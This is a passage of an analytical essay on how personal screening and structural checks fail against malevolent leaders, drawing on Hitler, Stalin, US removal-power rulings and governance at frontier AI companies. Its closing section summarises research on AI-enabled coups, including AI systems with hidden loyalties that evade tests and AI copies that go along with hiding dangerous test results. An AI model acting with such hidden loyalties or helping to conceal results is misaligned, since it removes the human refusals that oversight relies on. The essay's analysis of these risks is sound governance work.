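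President Paul von Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler chancellor in August 1932, saying he could not in good conscience hand the government to a party so intolerant of people who disagreed with it. He refused again in November. His judgement of the candidate worked as personal screening, because it kept a dangerous man out of office. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, did the most to overturn it. He negotiated with Hitler in January 1933 and persuaded the president to change his mind.

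Papen had arranged what looked like strong checks. Only two Nazis besides Hitler joined the cabinet, and conservatives held most of the posts. Papen became vice-chancellor, and Hindenburg agreed to receive Hitler only when Papen was present. Papen reportedly told a worried acquaintance that within two months they would have pushed Hitler into a corner.

The conservatives had counted cabinet seats but paid too little attention to what each one controlled. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazis, took charge of the interior ministry in Prussia, and with it the police of a state where about three fifths of Germans lived. After a fire at the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. On 23 March, 52 days into the arrangement that was supposed to contain Hitler, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament's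 approval.

Papen's checks might well have restrained an ordinary coalition partner who needed parliament's support and would resign on losing it. He judged them by their record with ordinary politicians, but Hitler had a private army of several hundred thousand stormtroopers and had openly promised to destroy the parliamentary system. An organization makes a similar mistake when it estimates its capture rate from people who were never especially dangerous. A president who has already turned a man down twice should consider how the checks would hold up against the most dangerous kind of officeholder.

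Misjudgement explains only part of this, because the people relying on some of the checks that Germany lost in those 52 days had never much wanted to keep them. Papen wanted to regain power and use the Nazis' mass support, and he had no wish to save parliamentary democracy, which he had spent his own time as chancellor trying to bypass. His conservative allies in parliament voted for the Enabling Act.

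## What is left of each defence once a malevolent person is in charge

Screening at entry has no further effect once the person is in office. The structural checks are all still there on the first day, and the leader has to wear them down. Hitler got rid of the checks on him in 52 days, but most officeholders who try to do the same need years, and what happens in those years depends almost entirely on the checks.

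In the invented example, each type of officeholder had one fixed chance of capturing the checks, but in practice that chance grows with time in office. A leader with a 3% chance of succeeding in any one year has a 14% chance over five years, 26% over ten and 46% over twenty. The chance is higher still for a leader who gains some ground every year.

### Screening the leader again

An organization can screen people again after appointing them, and this works reasonably well for subordinates. A manager who orders a new background check on an accountant doesn't depend on the accountant for a job. But the person at the top usually has some power over whoever would do the checking, so a personnel department can't easily investigate its own chief executive. The board could hire outside investigators, but only if enough directors are still willing to.

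Heads of government often skip even the initial screening. American officials who handle top-secret material go through the clearance investigations described earlier, but presidents and members of Congress get access by winning an election. Althaus and Baumann note that most elected or appointed posts in government require no personality test. There is a reasonable case for exempting elected leaders, because security officials who could disqualify the winner of an election could overrule the voters, and malevolent people would then have an incentive to join the security service.

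The United States Constitution contains something close to a repeat screen. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare the president unable to do the job, and the vice-president then takes over. But the president chose those department heads and can sack them. If the president disputes the declaration, it stands only if two thirds of each house of Congress support it, which is harder to get than an impeachment and conviction. Congress could give the department heads' role to some other body, but has never done so. The amendment also covers only inability, so it does not apply to a malevolent president who is capable of doing the job.

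A leader can also use screening against other people, as Soviet officials did with psychiatric examinations. Petro Grigorenko was a Soviet general who campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. In 1969 psychiatrists in Tashkent examined him and found him sane. The authorities then sent him to an institute in Moscow, where other psychiatrists found him insane, and he spent about five years in confinement. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness.

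Officials in democracies have done milder versions of this. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had clashed with him over the hydrogen bomb and picked the panel that heard the case. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process, 55 years after Oppenheimer died.

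As these cases show, the more the public trusts a test of malevolence, the more useful it is to a leader who controls the testers. This is a reason to be careful about who can order a second test, and on whom, but not to give up on screening candidates.

### How a leader wears down the checks

A leader can fill oversight bodies with allies, control what the overseers hear, cut their budgets, change their rules or frighten them. Each step makes the others easier. A board that gains two friendly directors will more readily let the chief executive set the agenda, and the other directors will then notice less.

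Most of these steps also have innocent explanations. Somebody has to fill vacancies, every department has its budget cut now and then, and rules go out of date. Overseers who object to any single step look petty, and by the time the pattern is obvious, there may not be enough of them left to act. So checks tend to fail gradually, although this may not be apparent until the checks are put under strain.

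How quickly a leader can take over an oversight body through appointments depends on how often its seats fall vacant. Suppose the body has nine members, none of them an ally at first, and the leader fills every vacancy and none of the leader's appointees leaves. The leader needs five seats for a majority. If members serve staggered three-year terms, three seats fall vacant each year, and the leader will have filled six after two years. If they serve staggered eighteen-year terms, one seat falls vacant every two years, and the leader won't have filled five until ten years have passed. A leader who can serve only eight years would fill four seats on the slower body, one short of a majority.

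This assumes that every appointee is certain to side with the leader. Suppose instead that in some decisive case each appointee has an 80% chance of siding with the leader, each of the other members has a 20% chance, and they all decide independently.

| Seats the leader has filled | Three vacancies a year | One vacancy every two years | Chance that a majority sides with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
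| 0 | At the start | At the start | 2% |
| 3 | 1 year | 6 years | 22% |
| 4 | During year 2 | 8 years | 39% |
| 5 | During year 2 | 10 years | 61% |
| 6 | 2 years | 12 years | 78% |
| 9 | 3 years | 18 years | 98% |

The risk rises steadily from the first appointment, with no special jump at the fifth seat, and on the slower body it is already 39% when the eight-year limit takes effect. The starting figure of 2% is probably too low, because members who belong to the same party or fear the same leader tend to give way together.

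Real vacancies occur at irregular intervals. Franklin Roosevelt had no Supreme Court seats to fill in his first term. In 1937 he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the existing nine, and the Senate refused. Seats began to fall vacant that year, and by early 1940 he had filled five of the nine.

A leader who can dismiss members does not have to wait for vacancies. With three allies on the nine-seat body, the leader can sack four of the other six and leave the allies with a three-to-two majority, as long as five members are enough for a quorum.

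### Whether appointees go along

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, studied monitoring in American companies by measuring the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Where this share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over bad results. They were also paid more, without their pay becoming correspondingly more sensitive to performance, and their companies invested more.

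Companies often measure a board's strength by counting its independent directors, those with no job at the company or business ties to it. Coles and colleagues found that the share of directors who were independent and had also joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how well a board monitored. Independent directors who joined later behaved much as if they were not independent. This fits the earlier evidence that powerful narcissistic chief executives tend to get directors like themselves, though this effect doesn't require any particular personality. Part of it may be innocent, since a board that has chosen a chief executive's colleagues to suit an agreed strategy has less reason to sack anyone. Even a board that is slow to act on bad results is far less compromised than one that would overlook a crime.

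Judges with secure jobs have sometimes been much more willing to oppose the person who appointed them. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and two of his four appointees voted against him. In 1974 it ordered President Nixon to hand over his White House tapes. Three of his appointees joined the unanimous ruling, and the fourth took no part. Across the two cases, five of the seven appointees who voted opposed the president who had chosen them, compared with 20% in the table. These cases are famous because the president lost, so they exaggerate how often this happens. Still, neither president could dismiss justices or cut their pay, whereas a company director usually needs the support of the rest of the board to be nominated again.

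Evidence from whole countries is more encouraging about checks. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) compared economic growth in the years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Such deaths are useful because their timing has little to do with the economy, whereas a recession may both slow growth and get a leader thrown out. Growth changed after the deaths by more than chance would explain, but mainly in autocracies. In democracies, they found no clear sign that who was in charge affected growth.

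This result is expected if checks limit what a leader can do, good or bad. But a democratic leader could persecute a minority without much effect on growth. The study also divides only 57 deaths into two groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect in democracies. A leader who dismantles the checks during a long period in office would also count as an autocrat by the time of death. The study therefore supports the view that checks work while they are in place, but it doesn't show how often malevolent leaders manage to remove them.

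### How Stalin got past both defences

The Bolsheviks, the communists who took power in Russia in 1917, set up a Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate in 1920 to look for waste and corruption in the ministries. They put Joseph Stalin in charge of it. He was already a minister and a member of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party, so he was inspecting a government he belonged to. This structural check failed before Stalin had done anything to weaken any such check.

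At a party congress in the spring of 1922, Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, a senior Bolshevik, objected that no one person could do all the jobs Stalin held. Lenin, the party's leader, defended Stalin, arguing in part that the inspectorate, which Stalin headed, needed a man with authority. Days later, the Central Committee, which ran the party between congresses, made Stalin its general secretary. Personal screening failed here. Lenin had known Stalin for well over a decade and either hadn't seen the traits he would soon complain of or hadn't minded them. Many of the other leaders seem to have thought of the job as paperwork, so they had little reason to worry about Stalin's character.

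The general secretary's job included control over appointments. Stalin's staff assigned thousands of party members to posts each year, including many local party secretaries. Those secretaries had a lot of influence over who attended the party congresses, which elected the Central Committee, which in turn chose the general secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". The party's main structural check on Stalin increasingly depended on people who owed him their jobs.

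Lenin, by now seriously ill, changed his mind. In notes he dictated in December 1922, he said that Stalin had concentrated enormous power in his hands and might not always use it cautiously enough. In January he added that Stalin was too rude, and asked his comrades to find a way to remove him from the post. This was a repeat screening by somebody who knew the candidate well, and its result was correct, but it could have no effect unless the Central Committee acted on it.

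Lenin also tried to repair the checks, but his repairs made matters worse. He wanted a larger Central Committee, partly to make a split in the party less likely. It grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 53 in 1924, and Stalin was better placed than anyone to influence who the new members were. Lenin also complained that the inspectorate had no authority and proposed merging it with the Central Control Commission, the party's disciplinary body. The party did this in 1923, but Valerian Kuibyshev, an ally of Stalin, took charge of the combined organization.

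Lenin died in January 1924, and that May his widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, passed the notes to the Central Committee. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who were then working with Stalin against their rival Leon Trotsky, argued that Lenin's fears had not come true. Stalin offered to resign, and the committee kept him. Officials read the notes to congress delegates in closed groups, and there was no open debate. Screening had worked this time, but a structural check, the committee's power to remove Stalin, failed. Zinoviev and Kamenev supported Stalin because they thought Trotsky was more dangerous. They were at least as prominent as Stalin in 1924, so fear of him can't explain the failure.

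Zinoviev and Kamenev fell out with Stalin in 1925, and he used both structural checks and personal screening against them. In 1927 the Central Committee and the Central Control Commission, which might have restrained him, expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev from the party. In 1935 the party re-examined every member's papers, and Nikolai Yezhov, who supervised the work and later ran the secret police, used it to hunt for supporters of Trotsky and Zinoviev. A Soviet court sentenced Zinoviev and Kamenev to death in 1936. The 1934 congress had elected 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee, and 98 of them were later arrested and shot, according to Khrushchev's 1956 speech denouncing Stalin.

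The checks that Stalin defeated were already weak. The Bolsheviks had suppressed the other parties, and in 1921, with Lenin's support, they banned organized factions inside their own. After that, colleagues who joined forces against the general secretary risked expulsion. In a country with independent courts and a legal opposition, he would have faced far stronger checks, and his control over party appointments would not have been nearly enough to overcome them.

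### Removing overseers in the United States

How fast a leader can replace overseers depends heavily on whether the leader can dismiss them. American law on such dismissals changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026. The rules apply to every president, whatever their character, and the recent cases tested what those rules can do.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies. Congress created the posts in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. In 2022 Congress tightened the rules on removing them, and according to Law & Crime, a president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons."

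President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, days into his second term. TribLive reported that each received the same two-sentence email, which mentioned "changing priorities", and that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general. Eight of them sued. The government's lawyers argued that a president can remove an inspector general without showing cause and doesn't have to wait 30 days after telling Congress.

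In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had obviously broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them. She held that losing 30 days of work was not the irreparable harm they had to show to get their jobs back, and noted that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). At a hearing that March, she had been concerned that the government could put them on leave as soon as they returned, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

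The law delays a dismissal and makes the president explain it, but doesn't prevent it. This helps only if Congress wants to use the 30 days. A president who ignores the rule risks a lawsuit over back pay, which the eight are also seeking, according to Spector, but by then the office is vacant or has a new occupant. But an inspector general whom nobody could remove might be incompetent or malevolent, and would answer to no one.

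The larger change came in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and by law a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that he could do this, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissals.

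Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. He relied on Hamilton's warning in *The Federalist* that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". On this argument, officials who use the president's power but are free to defy the president don't answer to the voters either. Roberts added that officials whom Congress protects from the president often end up serving Congress, and that if Congress could impose any "reasonable" limit on removal, it could take most of the government out of the president's hands.

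Even people who worry mainly about malevolent leaders have some reason to want members to be dismissible, because protection from dismissal also protects a malevolent leader's allies. On the slower nine-seat body, a leader who left after ten years with five appointees in place would leave behind a majority that lasted another ten years. A successor who could dismiss them could repair the body in a day.

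Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, answered that the power to dismiss commissioners undoes the other safeguards as well. A president could fire everyone in the seats reserved for the other party, end a long term at any time, or dismiss enough members to leave only the chair. She also noted that presidents already had plenty of influence, since they often name the chair, can use the budget process to affect an agency's policies, and could always remove a commissioner for neglect or malfeasance.

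Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. Congress has given these commissions power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and a president now controls all of it. A business might survive one agency's investigation only to face a second agency's new rule and a third agency's prosecution. Congress gave these powers away by simple majority, but taking them back over a president's veto requires two thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the courts to stop Congress from handing over such powers. This would limit the damage any president could do, even if no overseer were brave enough to object, but it would take many cases, and a majority of the court has not yet committed to it.

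The FTC oversees companies, not the president, so losing its independence doesn't weaken oversight of the White House. The Merit Systems Protection Board is closer to a check on the government itself, since it hears the cases of federal employees who say they were punished for reporting wrongdoing. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that a president threatened by such reports could now replace the board's members with loyalists. That would give employees less reason to report wrongdoing and leave other overseers with less information. The justices did not rule on this board, although Sotomayor listed it among the bodies the decision would probably affect.

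They did leave some exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided five to four, for now, with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the president had tried to dismiss for cause. The ruling was narrow. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not let her argue her case. The ABA Journal reported that Roberts wrote that the government's position would let a president remove a governor "without any notice before, and without any judicial check after". The dispute could still take years to finish.

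The notice rule helped Cook but did almost nothing for the inspectors general. A president needs a good reason to remove a Federal Reserve governor, so a hearing lets the governor contest that reason and gives a court something to review. A president can remove an inspector general without one, so proper notice only tells the inspector general when to leave.

Protections can also fail because they depend on each other. Requiring a board's approval for a dismissal adds little protection if the leader can dismiss the board's members too. The law required an advisory board's approval before anyone could remove Michael Abramowitz, the director of the government-funded broadcaster Voice of America. The administration removed him without it, when dismissals of its members had left the board unable to vote, as Notice & Comment describes. A district court blocked his removal and an appeals court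 refused to suspend that order, but both rulings came before *Slaughter*.

The argument has since moved to lower-ranking officials. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted the administration's claim that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction, and a full federal appeals court has agreed to review that decision (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). In October a district judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected the claim that civil service law usurps the president's power. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). Another such lawsuit was still proceeding in December (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge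 to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

Career staff collect most of the evidence that inspectors general, commissioners and courts rely on. If presidents can dismiss these staff at will too, a new ally at the head of an oversight body could replace its investigators. Otherwise, the staff may keep investigating and recording what they find, even if their new boss would prefer that they stopped.

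## Screening and checks at frontier AI companies

The heads of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, answer mostly to bodies that their own companies set up through charters, share classes and voluntary promises, whereas Congress created the watchdogs that oversee an American president. Althaus and Baumann worry most about a malevolent leader with advanced technology, so the defences at the companies that make it matter a good deal.

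### Who vets the chief executives

Nobody outside the frontier AI companies screens their leaders for character. No American law requires it, and none of the leading developers appears to publish a character test of its own. A board may order a private background check before it appoints a chief executive, but several of these companies never held an open search for the job. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI four years before he became its chief executive. The closest a founder comes to a job interview is meeting investors, who mainly want to know whether the company will make money.

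Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, proposed stricter screening in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023). He compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks leaders of AI companies should face standards similar to those the US military uses to assess people who handle nuclear weapons. His sample test has forty statements in eight groups, including poor impulse control, mistrust, lack of empathy and a history of aggression. He believes the first three groups alone would keep chief executives with dark personalities away from potentially cataclysmic decisions.

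The sample is a self-assessment, though Watkins says that trained psychologists would conduct the real assessment. The sample looks much better at catching clumsy malevolence than skilled malevolence. A patient manipulator can truthfully deny making decisions on the spur of the moment or finding long-term projects hard, and will lie about the empathy items. Other statements would count against harmless people, such as "I worry a lot about making mistakes", which is arguably a good quality in someone building a dangerous technology.

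Watkins concedes that dark traits can help an ordinary technology company, because a bold and self-assured chief executive attracts money and staff. He wants "lighter and wiser personalities" to oversee AI companies' decisions but doesn't explain who would pick them. If the government picked them, it could bar a chief executive for defying it, much as officials used the security clearance process against Oppenheimer.

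80,000 Hours has suggested making non-malevolence a condition of influence over powerful technologies, but most other recent proposals focus on what companies do rather than on individuals' character.

### Who can remove them

At Meta, in practice, only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can remove the chief executive. He holds about 60% of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Meta's directors could formally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI. At Alphabet, which owns Google, neither founder is chief executive, but the two have for years held a little over half the votes between them, so they can remove the person who runs the company.

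Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. When it joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, it had two centres of control:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors, four out of seven. This power comes from a special share.
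- The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those include the election of the other three directors.

Neither body can sack the chief executive directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust would have to act through the directors it elects. If the other three directors always sided with the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for dismissal. If each had an 80% chance of voting for a justified dismissal, and they decided independently, the vote would succeed about 41% of the time. The trust could replace a reluctant director, but that would take time and require attentive trustees.

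Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so Dario Amodei needs the votes of three of the other six. Those six include his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The share eventually lapses if fewer than three eligible founders remain.

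A vacancy can matter as much as these rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing, when one of the four board seats that the trust fills was empty. The chief executive could break ties, and so would have had the deciding vote if the three directors elected by the trust had disagreed with the other three.

The trust's independence also depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called choosing five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Choosing trustees is itself a form of personal screening. If the founders misjudge people, or prefer people who agree with them, that weakens both their screening of leaders and the trust's check on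 those leaders.

Two other details weaken the trust somewhat. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules would otherwise leave nominations to independent directors.

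### OpenAI's board uses its power

The best-known test of a power to remove leaders at an AI company took place in November 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had no vote on the board and most of its members had no shares in the company, so on paper it was an unusually strong check.

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear when she tried to bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job leading a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow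 him, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. By 22 November he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Two people who signed the letter had helped bring about the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had told Altman he was fired. Murati had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management, and she was the first to sign, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as summarized in 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

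The people involved explain the episode differently. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Murati said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, although she also testified that she had been concerned about his leadership. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own position would influence the outcome.

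In March 2024, a review that OpenAI commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian account, adds that the reviewers thought the board had acted hastily and given Altman no chance to respond. They concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it, which the company took as support for keeping him. Two directors who had joined as part of the deal for his return oversaw the review. The findings may still be right, but outsiders can't check them because OpenAI published only a summary.

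Whether or not OpenAI's board was right about Altman, it had the legal power to fire him and did so, but the decision was reversed five days later. The directors couldn't make anyone else work for his successor. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The new directors were chosen in negotiations between the two sides, and Altman did not regain his own seat until the following March, so the board was not captured in the strict sense. But future directors will remember what happened to those who fired him, and that would deter them from removing a malevolent chief executive as much as an honest one.

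The outcome may have depended on how the board acted. The directors told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, so the staff had little to weigh against the risk of losing their company. A board that had gathered evidence, warned its main investor and lined up a successor might have kept its decision. The investors' position also matters. When five major investors turned against Travis Kalanick at Uber in 2017, he left and did not come back. *When founders lose control* (Mathur, 2026) lists several other founders who lost their posts. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and was back within eleven days, according to ABC 10 News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). Because he resigned, his return is weaker evidence about a board's power to remove a chief executive.

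The Olympus scandal is a reason not to make it easier for boards to dismiss people. In October 2011 the board of Olympus, a Japanese camera and medical equipment maker, dismissed Michael Woodford about two weeks after he became chief executive. He had been asking about suspicious payments, including a fee of roughly $687 million for help with an acquisition. Investigators later found that the company had hidden more than $1.7 billion in losses. An employee revolt on his behalf would have been a useful check on the board.

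### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, partly set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's plans, counts twenty concessions. The main ones bearing on control are:

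- Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
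- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the foundation's governance rights, and they can go to court over a dispute, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

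This is stronger than an earlier plan that would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain calls the rule about safety decisions the most important concession. The rule would help a director who wanted to block a profitable but dangerous release, because shareholders could not complain that the director had ignored their interests.

The main objection is that the foundation's board and the company's board overlap. At the time of the deal, OpenAI said that everyone on the foundation's board would also serve on the company's board, some as observers. A legal expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) called the extent of the overlap a big question. Altman sat on both boards. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but where the boards share members, the foundation's board would be deciding whether to dismiss its own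 members from the company's board.

OpenAI has since made some progress on this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Kolter and Christiano appear to satisfy the condition, but the other directors can outvote them.

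Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself has the same difficulty, because its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. A safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion.

The safety committee also has to know when to step in. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If that group reported only what the chief executive wanted the committee to hear, the committee would be relying on information the chief executive controlled, as the SEC's examiners relied on records from Madoff.

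Nobody has tried to remove a chief executive under the new rules. The rules do nothing about the two pressures that decided the outcome of the 2023 attempt, an investor's job offer and the employees' willingness to accept it. The conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

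### The promises of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside safety researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic employees may share most things with them, but not the models' basic designs, or architectures, which the company considers too likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

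An embedded evaluator can see things that a visiting auditor would miss, and can talk to staff informally. But the company invites the evaluators, sets the limits and can presumably end the arrangement. The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers that autumn. The company said that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but in either case other employees may now be more careful about whom they talk to.

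On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that dropped its auditor would break its promise without breaking the law. The companies will choose their auditors unless the government's overseer does.

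State law is harder to escape. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors and protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). If a law required an audit, a leader could no longer refuse one. But if the developer still hired and paid the auditor, its leader could choose who did the audit, which matters more to a leader with something to hide than whether there is one.

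In *Frontier AI Auditing*, written before the accord, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Their remedies include standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

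One framework for auditing frontier AI companies has four levels, graded by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which the framework describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the framework describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. So even the best audit available today depends on the company being fairly honest, which it would not be under a malevolent leader.

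| Overseer | Who chooses its members | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, after founders helped choose the first ones | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | Appoints and removes every company director, and can halt a release |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Voters | Can go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions |
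| Embedded evaluators | The company | Report what they find, within agreed limits |
| Auditors under the accord | Probably the company | Report what they find |

The two attorneys general are the only overseers here whom nobody at the company helped choose. They are also the furthest from its daily work, and OpenAI's senior staff need to meet them only four times a year.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

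All these overseers depend on employees to notice problems, report them and sometimes refuse to go along. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader needs far fewer willing people. The same applies inside a company, where the leader could be the person who controls the AI systems.

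They identify three dangers. A leader could build a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties that tests would miss and that would show only later. And a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself, leaving everyone else unable to resist.

Suppose that hiding a dangerous test result needs the help of 20 employees, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and telling the board. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is only 12%. With five employees, it is 59%. If 20 copies of one AI system do the work instead, and the system has the same 10% chance of refusing, the copies will tend to make the same decision, so the chance that none refuses is close to 90%. Real employees don't decide independently either, since they may all fear the same boss, so the figures for employees are too optimistic.

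Replacing employees with AI systems would also weaken screening, because an executive who mostly directs AI systems has fewer close colleagues for a screener to ask. Structural checks would lose witnesses for the same reason, so both defences could fail from the same cause.

In the invented example, suppose the loss of witnesses raises the screen's miss rate from 10% to 20% for clumsy candidates and from 70% to 80% for skilled ones. Suppose it also raises the capture rate from 10% to 30% for clumsy candidates and from 60% to 90% for skilled ones. The weaker screen alone would raise joint failure from 5.1% to 6.6%, and the weaker checks alone would raise it to 9.0%. Together they would raise it to 12.6%, which is more than the sum of the two separate increases.

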